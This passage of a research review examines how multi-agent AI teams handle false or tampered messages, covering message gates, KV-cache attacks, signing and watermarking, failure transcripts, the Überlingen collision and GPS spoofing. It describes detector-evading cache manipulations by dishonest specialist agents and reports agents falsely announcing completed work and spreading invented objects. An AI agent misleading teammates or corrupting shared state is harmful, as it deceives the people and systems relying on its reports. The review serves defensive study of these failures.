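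There is less evidence on false messages. Hu and colleagues tested three kinds in the corridor scenario: messages with altered fields, old messages presented as new, and messages chosen with full knowledge of the receiver's network to change its action. The third kind did the most damage. Herald's checks restored much of the lost performance, even when attacks were more frequent than in training. But each kind of attack had its own checker, trained on examples of that attack, and in a real deployment nobody would know in advance which checker to use.

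Discarding whole messages can throw away useful information. When the attacker altered only 10 of a message's 33 fields, teams without the checker could win more often than teams with it, and more often than teams that faced no attack. So many messages were already missing that receiving one with 23 correct fields was better than receiving none.

A gate that judges each part of a message separately could keep the correct parts. *Symbolic-Vector Attention Fusion for Collective Intelligence* (Xu, 2026) proposes such a gate, SVAF, for agents that work in different areas, such as a programming assistant and a fitness coach. Each message has seven fields: focus, issue, intent, motivation, commitment, perspective and mood. For each field, a neural network produces a number between 0 and 1. The receiver keeps the incoming field almost unchanged if the number is near 1, and blends it with its own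 memory if the number is near 0. For example, a fitness coach that hears about an exhausted programmer should take in the exhaustion and ignore the code details.

SVAF sorted messages from stories it had not seen into "accept", "accept with caution" and "reject" with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for a single similarity score for the whole message and 73.1% for a simpler field-by-field method. However, 67% of the messages belonged in "accept with caution", so a program that always gave that answer would have done about the same as the single similarity score.

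SVAF's labels measure whether a message is relevant and recent, not whether it is true, so a relevant lie should pass. SVAF also delivers a message's mood field, unless the mood is neutral, even when it rejects the rest of the message, so a rejected peer can still convey false alarm or false calm. Xu reports that the gate learned on its own that mood matters most across domains, but training rewarded the network for giving mood more weight than the average of the other fields.

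The version in everyday use also discards messages whose seven fields all closely match something in memory. This stops an agent from counting a paraphrase as new evidence. Entropy-delta gating is meant to do the same by keeping senders silent when they have nothing new to report. But a gate that discards close matches would also discard evidence from a second, independent source, which will often report the same thing in similar words.

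### When hidden states are false or altered

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested hidden-state sharing with dishonest senders. In the system tested, several specialists each hold part of the evidence, and a coordinator answers the question. Each specialist sends the coordinator a short text message and its whole KV cache. The main tests used Qwen3-4B and 65 hidden-profile problems from HiddenBench.

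Without an attack, the coordinator's answer exactly matched the correct one in 22 of 65 problems (0.338) when it received caches and in 15 (0.231) when it received only the text messages. A difference this size could easily be chance (p = 0.14). A larger test on 7,405 HotPotQA questions, which also require several pieces of evidence, is more convincing, with scores of 0.450 with caches and 0.244 with text only.

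These results fit the audit by Cheng and colleagues, because the specialists had private facts to convey. In a separate check, the coordinator solved 21 problems, and removing a single specialist made its answer wrong on 10 of them.

The small test is hard to interpret. A single agent that saw all the evidence scored 0.277, less than the team that shared caches, so some of the team's advantage may come from something other than shared evidence. The text messages were also short, and Siboni and colleagues obtained far higher scores on HiddenBench by forwarding the original evidence as text, although their models and scoring were different. The caches took about 279 megabytes per problem.

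Brito and Baquero then had one specialist in each problem lie, or altered part of its cache. The table shows the share of exact answers and how many of the 65 altered caches a simple check detected. The check rejects a specialist whose stored numbers are unusually large compared with the others'.

| What one specialist sent | Exact answers | Detected by the size check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cache | 0.323 | – |
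| A false claim, sent in the normal way | 0.231 | Not tested |
| Random numbers in part of the cache | 0.000 | 65 of 65 |
| Part of the cache greatly enlarged | 0.000 | 65 of 65 |
| Part of the cache with its signs reversed | 0.354 | – |
| Changes designed to mislead, at normal size | 0.077 | 0 of 65 |

The false claim was the only one of these attacks that a dishonest agent could carry out just by lying. The coordinator chose the answer the liar wanted on 27 of the 65 problems. Accuracy fell from 21 right answers to 15, but the drop was not statistically significant.

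Corrupting the numbers did far more damage. Random or enlarged numbers made every correct answer wrong, but they were easy to detect, and removing the affected specialist restored the score to between 0.338 and 0.385. Carefully designed changes left only 5 right answers out of 65, and the check never detected them. Results were similar in a test on 100 HotPotQA questions, where the score fell from 0.470 to 0.160 and the check detected nothing.

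This attack required complete access to the coordinator's network for each problem. When the attacker reused changes designed for a different problem, the score was 0.246, which was not clearly below normal. The attack is therefore a realistic worst case for teams built on openly available models, but much less realistic for teams whose models are secret.

Checking the visible text did not help. In the test with false claims, a verifier that read the text messages rejected 33 of the 65 lying specialists and 89 of the 188 honest ones, roughly half of each. It could not detect altered caches, because the text could remain reasonable. Brito and Baquero also trained a detector on the caches. When the attacker designed its changes with that detector in mind, the detector caught none of them, and the team did slightly worse than if it had removed a specialist at random.

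### Signatures and watermarks for caches

Brito and Baquero had more success checking whether a cache has changed since the sender produced it. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the cache, the sender's identity, the task and the text message. The receiver recomputes the code, and any change to the cache produces a mismatch. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones.

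A standard authentication code should do this, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The researchers had not saved the full caches from their earlier runs, so they worked partly from recorded descriptions of them. However, separate tests on real caches confirmed that changing a single value is enough for rejection.

The receiver also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection. On HiddenBench, leaving out the affected specialist scored 0.338, while falling back on its text message scored 0.185. On HotPotQA, the text was slightly better, at 0.460 against 0.450. The HiddenBench score without the specialist was no lower than the honest score of 0.323, which is odd because these problems are supposed to need every specialist's evidence. This is another reason to be cautious about scores from 65 problems.

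As with signed messages between robots, authentication cannot detect a sender that signs false content, whether the sender is lying, mistaken or controlled by an attacker.

Beheshti and Xu (2026) tried to narrow this gap in *KVMARK* with a watermark, a faint pattern that the sender adds to the cached keys and values. The pattern depends on a secret key and on the text, which is meant to stop an old cache from passing as a new one. Later agents add to a cache without rewriting it, so the pattern can still be checked after the cache has passed through them.

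In a team of four agents, the method detected every attack in 1,500 handovers with no false alarms. It also flagged all 17 changed layers and none of the 19 unchanged ones. The watermark had no measurable effect on accuracy, which was 92.4% on GSM8K with it and 92.0% without it.

Identifying altered layers could let a layer-wise gate block them and admit the rest. This may not be safe, though, because a partial cache can behave unpredictably.

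Beheshti and Xu argue that a compromised agent cannot produce a valid watermark without the secret key. But in their design each agent holds its own key, so an agent that turns dishonest can put a valid watermark on a false cache. They acknowledge that later checks only partly address this case.

### The case for layer-wise gating as a safeguard

Layer-wise gates were not built as a defence, and the evidence for using them as one is uneven.

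| Claim | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|
| Gates improve accuracy when senders are honest | Tested. In Cache-to-Cache, they added about 3 percentage points on average, with small models |
| Sending fewer layers limits what a peer can convey | Suggested by KVComm, without a controlled comparison |
| Closing layers protects a right answer from a false message | Not tested |
| Gates close when a message is false | Not tested, and impossible for Cache-to-Cache's gates, which are fixed after training |
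| Gates that block false messages still admit corrections | Not tested |

None of these studies tested a layer-wise gate with deliberately false content. Brito and Baquero put altered caches into a system without such a gate, and Herald and SVAF evaluate messages or fields rather than layers.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give the receiver some evidence of its own, let the sender hold either a true or a false fact, and vary how many layers are open. They would first have to confirm, as Cheng and colleagues did, that the channel delivers the fact. The most useful comparison would be with a gate that leaves every layer open but reduces the sender's influence equally at each one. If closing particular layers gave no better combination of Resistance and Receptivity than this gate, choosing layers would make the system more complex but no safer. The test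 should also include an attacker that knows which layers are open, since attackers can easily study a gate that never changes.

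## Failures recorded in transcripts and accident reports

Researchers planted most of the false messages in the experiments so far, so these can't show whether such messages also arise by accident. Transcripts of agent teams and official accident reports can show whether they do, and often how the failure unfolded. These records are weaker evidence of how often failures happen, because people mostly study the records of things that went wrong. They also can't establish whether a safeguard would have helped, since nobody reran the same events with one in place.

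The transcripts below come from artificial tasks, but nobody scripted the errors in them.

### Trusting an old message over a current reading

In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents collect wood, sand and stone on a grid and deliver them to warehouses with limited room for each material. Each agent saw only the squares around it and could message its teammates.

In one run, a teammate twice told an agent carrying four units of sand that a nearby warehouse had room for sand. At the warehouse, the agent's own reading showed room for wood and stone but none for sand. The agent blamed the contradiction on "a sync lag" and tried unsuccessfully to unload anyway, "trusting the team's verified report over stale per-type display".

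The agent mistook the older of its two sources for the newer one. The reading was current, while the messages were two and three rounds old. The agent also seems to have added the word "verified" itself. A rule that prefers the newer of two reports about the same warehouse would have resolved the conflict correctly. The mistake did little harm because trying to unload took only one round.

In another run, an agent with sand to deliver learned from a teammate about a distant warehouse it had never seen. It travelled there, checked that there was room for the sand, and unloaded. Messages were useful overall, raising teams' scores by about 5 to 10 points out of 100 under the best arrangement.

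The same benchmark also contains the opposite error, in which an agent misses what its peer knows. Two agents had to work out which of two authors had won more awards. One agent's documents listed three awards for one author and none for the other, so it answered before its partner could report that the other author had won four.

Chu and colleagues chose 40 failures per task from the lowest-scoring 30% of runs. They sorted the warehouse game failures into categories such as low efficiency and poor exploration, with no separate category for misplaced trust. The unloading incident therefore shows that an agent can override a correct observation when there is no attacker and no majority against it, but not how often this happens.

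### False announcements of completed work

A false message can do more damage if it persuades a team to stop working. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on simulated household chores. Every agent could go anywhere in parallel tasks, but in sequential tasks each agent had its own rooms and had to hand objects to the others.

In 1% to 1.5% of runs, an agent falsely announced that the team had finished. In one example, an agent reported that everything was on the bathroom counter, and the team waited until time ran out. None of the runs with a false announcement succeeded, while other runs succeeded 73.7% of the time on parallel tasks and 40.9% on sequential ones.

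A team that stops early is bound to fail, so the size of the drop mostly reflects how often other teams succeeded. The failure was also rare. The paper's other counts suggest that there were about 40 such runs and that they lowered the overall success rate by at most about one percentage point.

An honest mistake about a single object can have a similar effect. One agent announced it was fetching a wineglass but picked up a dish bowl. Two teammates assumed it had dealt with the wineglass, and nobody looked for it.

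Switching off messages would prevent these failures but cause many more. On sequential tasks, the success rate of teams running on Gemma4-31B fell from 82% to 18% without messages.

Agents also corrected themselves and each other, for example by pointing out that a teammate was carrying milk instead of juice. Among runs where agents picked up the wrong object a similar number of times, those with corrections had a success rate 2.4 percentage points higher on parallel tasks and 11.8 points higher on sequential ones. Without that adjustment, parallel runs with a correction succeeded less often than the rest (67.3% versus 74.1%), because agents mostly made corrections after someone had picked up a wrong object. A simple count from transcripts can therefore make a useful safeguard look like a cause of failure.

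### A kettle that nobody had moved

Messages between agents did more harm than good in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026). A robot and a humanoid shared chores in a simulated house, starting in different rooms. The table shows results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two other models also did worse with messages, though all three models are now old.

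| Messages | Tasks completed | Decisions where both agents chose the same action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 94.1% |
| Each message uses up a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% |

The exact completion rates are uncertain because they don't correspond to whole numbers of runs out of the stated sample of 80. Without messages, the agents almost always duplicated each other's work. This was wasteful but may have helped, because one agent's mistake didn't stop the other from doing the job.

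One transcript shows how agents can come to agree on a false belief. The first step was to move an electric kettle from the kitchen to the entryway. The robot immediately announced that it had done this, but the humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle. The humanoid then confirmed that the kettle was in the entryway, while the robot reported that it didn't know where the kettle was. The humanoid "corrected" the robot, and the robot agreed.

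The robot's own false claim had come back to it as apparent confirmation, much like the accidental preferences that spread among agents searching a grid. It also outweighed the fact that neither agent had been able to find the kettle. The pair eventually gave up on the other two objects in the task and reported putting the kettle on a dining-room chair. They completed none of the task, compared with 83% of it when they worked without messages. (The paper adds that the simulation never contained a kettle, which is hard to reconcile with the 83%.)

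Across the study, neither agent had seen 60% to 69% of the objects that agents mentioned. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame this invented content for the lower success rates. However, the figure also includes objects that agents had good reason to mention, such as a toy named in the instructions that they had not yet found. Even in the paper's example of a helpful conversation, neither agent had seen half the objects in one message.

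The study's measure of shared beliefs has another weakness. It counts the receiver as believing in every object a message mentions, but it doesn't add an invented object to the sender's beliefs. An invented object therefore counts as a disagreement until the receiver mentions it in a reply, even if both agents already believe it exists. The kettle transcript is better evidence that invented content spreads, because the agents acted on that content.

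### Coding 3,211 failed debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) coded a large collection of transcripts rather than single ones, which researchers may pick because they are striking. They ran 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, usually with three, five or seven agents debating for up to five rounds. The teams gave a wrong answer in 3,543 cases, and the researchers coded the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

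Language models did most of the labelling. One summarised each transcript and proposed three to eight descriptions of what had gone wrong, with supporting evidence. The researchers and their models then merged similar descriptions into a fixed set of labels. Three people also checked each of 200 randomly chosen transcripts. The automatic labels matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 for the detailed labels.

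A transcript could have several labels. The table shows the ones that matter most here.

| Label | Transcripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |
| Premature consensus | 1,913 | 59.6% |
| Social convergence without verification (a type of premature consensus) | 1,053 | 32.8% |
| Ignored or weakly challenged evidence or reasoning | 156 | 4.9% |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 0.03% |

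Finding only one case of sycophancy is surprising, because models in the conformity experiments gave up, on average, between about 13% and 63% of their right answers when all their peers were wrong.

Most of the discrepancy comes from overlapping labels. Pitre and colleagues define sycophancy as deferring to or agreeing with another agent, a user or a majority without evaluating the claim independently. Their definition of social convergence includes cases where "agents agree because others agree". The coders could put almost any case of conformity under either label, and they nearly always chose social convergence. The 1,053 cases of social convergence are therefore a much better guide to conformity than the single case of sycophancy.

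The situations also differ, because a conformity rate covers only cases in which a model starts with the right answer and faces wrong peers, which may be uncommon in an ordinary debate. In about 19% of the debates, a minority had the right answer at the start. That answer lost in about 70% of these debates, rising from 59% with three agents to 88% with seven. The 70% figure is higher than the laboratory averages, but it measures the team's final answer, and an agent can be outvoted without changing its own answer.

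A third difficulty is that transcripts don't show why an agent changed its answer. An agent that switches sides and writes a new argument will look persuaded, even if it switched only because the others agreed with each other. An experiment can test for this by asking the same question with and without peers, but a transcript shows only what happened with peers present.

Hindsight may also affect the labels, since quick agreement looks premature once the answer is known to be wrong. The researchers found premature consensus in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of 500 successful ones, but they had told the coding model the outcome only for the failures.

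Another part of the study used 152 pairs of debates. In each pair, both debates addressed the same question, but one ended with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The coding model, which was not shown the outcomes, found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. This greatly weakens the case that early agreement caused the failures, although this part of the study defined premature consensus slightly differently.

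The study's best evidence about remedies comes from controlled comparisons rather than the labels. Letting agents retrieve documents lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required several pieces of evidence. Increasing the team size from three to seven agents made no significant difference.

### The Überlingen collision

Aircraft record what their crews heard, said and did, so accident investigators can reconstruct events in more detail than most transcripts allow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published the official account in 2004 as *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*.

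Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. Each had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | – |
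| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend as TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew follows |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | – |
| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | – | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | – |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

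The Tupolev's crew noticed that the on-board advice to climb contradicted the controller's instruction. Three seconds after the advice, the copilot pointed it out, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned this and mentioned the advice again eight seconds before the collision. He had no official function on that flight, so he had little authority in the cockpit.

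The controller's second message also wrongly placed the other aircraft ahead and to the right, while the Tupolev's display showed it on the left. The crew remarked on this too but kept descending. The controller had given both instructions before the Boeing's crew reported that it was descending, so he also had incomplete information.

The crews had no clear rule for such a conflict. The BFU found regulations and instructions from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines to be incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the international rules were ambiguous enough for regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently. One crew could therefore follow the controller while the other followed TCAS.

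The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets international standards, now gives TCAS advice priority over a controller's instructions, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on the pilots' website Code7700. This simple gate settles in advance which source prevails, so a crew does not have to judge the controller's reliability within seconds. It also makes the two aircraft's actions compatible if both crews follow it. If only one crew does, the aircraft can still collide, as happened at Überlingen.

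TCAS coordinates both aircraft directly, whereas the controller had instructed only one. Because TCAS relies on signals from the other aircraft, the rule doesn't simply put an agent's own evidence ahead of a peer's report.

The accident report strongly supports the rule, because the Boeing was descending and a climb would have taken the Tupolev away from it. But one accident can't show how well the rule works overall, including when TCAS is wrong or a crew reacts too slowly. The collision also had other causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and his employer had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

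### False satellite signals

A false satellite signal can mislead every aircraft or ship within range, not just one crew, as the controller's instruction did. Receivers calculate their position and the time from weak satellite signals. *Jamming* drowns these signals out, so the receiver loses its position. *Spoofing* imitates them, so the receiver may calculate a false position without any sign that something is wrong.

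Spoofed aircraft may report consistent but false positions, and systems within one aircraft can have the same problem. Franklin (2026) explains in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, written for the European aviation safety agency EASA, that flight management, terrain warnings and surveillance can all use satellite navigation. If these systems agree, they may only be repeating the same error.

GPS interference is now common. Aircraft in a data-sharing programme recorded about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. That is about 49 losses per 1,000 flights, although one flight can have several. The count doesn't depend on pilots filing reports, so it is better evidence of frequency than most case records. However,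 it includes only lost signals, so it can miss spoofing, which can leave a receiver with a strong signal and a false position.

Estimates of spoofing are much less certain. EASA put the number of incidents in 2025 at about 6,000, a quarter of them during the approach to landing. But spoofing may be 50 times as common as reported, according to an *Aviation Week* article in RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). An ICAO presentation (2026) compared pilots' reports with interference detected by other means and found that pilots had reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of it, which would make the true number 12 to 38 times the reported one.

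The effects can also outlast the false signal. The ICAO presentation includes an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. Each aircraft broadcasts an integrity value, which indicates how much others can rely on its reported position. About 74% of the aircraft broadcast a good value again once they had left the affected area. Others recovered later over Europe, but about 10%, or 40 flights, were still broadcasting the lowest value when they reached the ocean. Receivers can at least tell from this value that they shouldn't rely on the position. A spoofed aircraft that broadcast a false position with a good value would be more dangerous.

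The Irish broadcaster RTÉ lists two ways for crews to cross-check their position. They can compare satellite positions with other navigation sources, and they can use several satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo. The second check should expose an attacker that imitates only one system, but it protects less against one that imitates or jams several at once. Ground beacons and inertial sensors, which track an aircraft's own movements, are more independent. But inertial navigation can still go wrong if the aircraft routinely corrects it with satellite positions and accepts a false one.

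These are reasons to expect some checks to work better than others, but they don't show that those checks did. The IATA, EASA and ICAO figures count interference and recovery but don't compare flights that used different cross-checks. To find out which checks work, investigators would also need records from flights on which a crew or an on-board system rejected a false position and continued safely.
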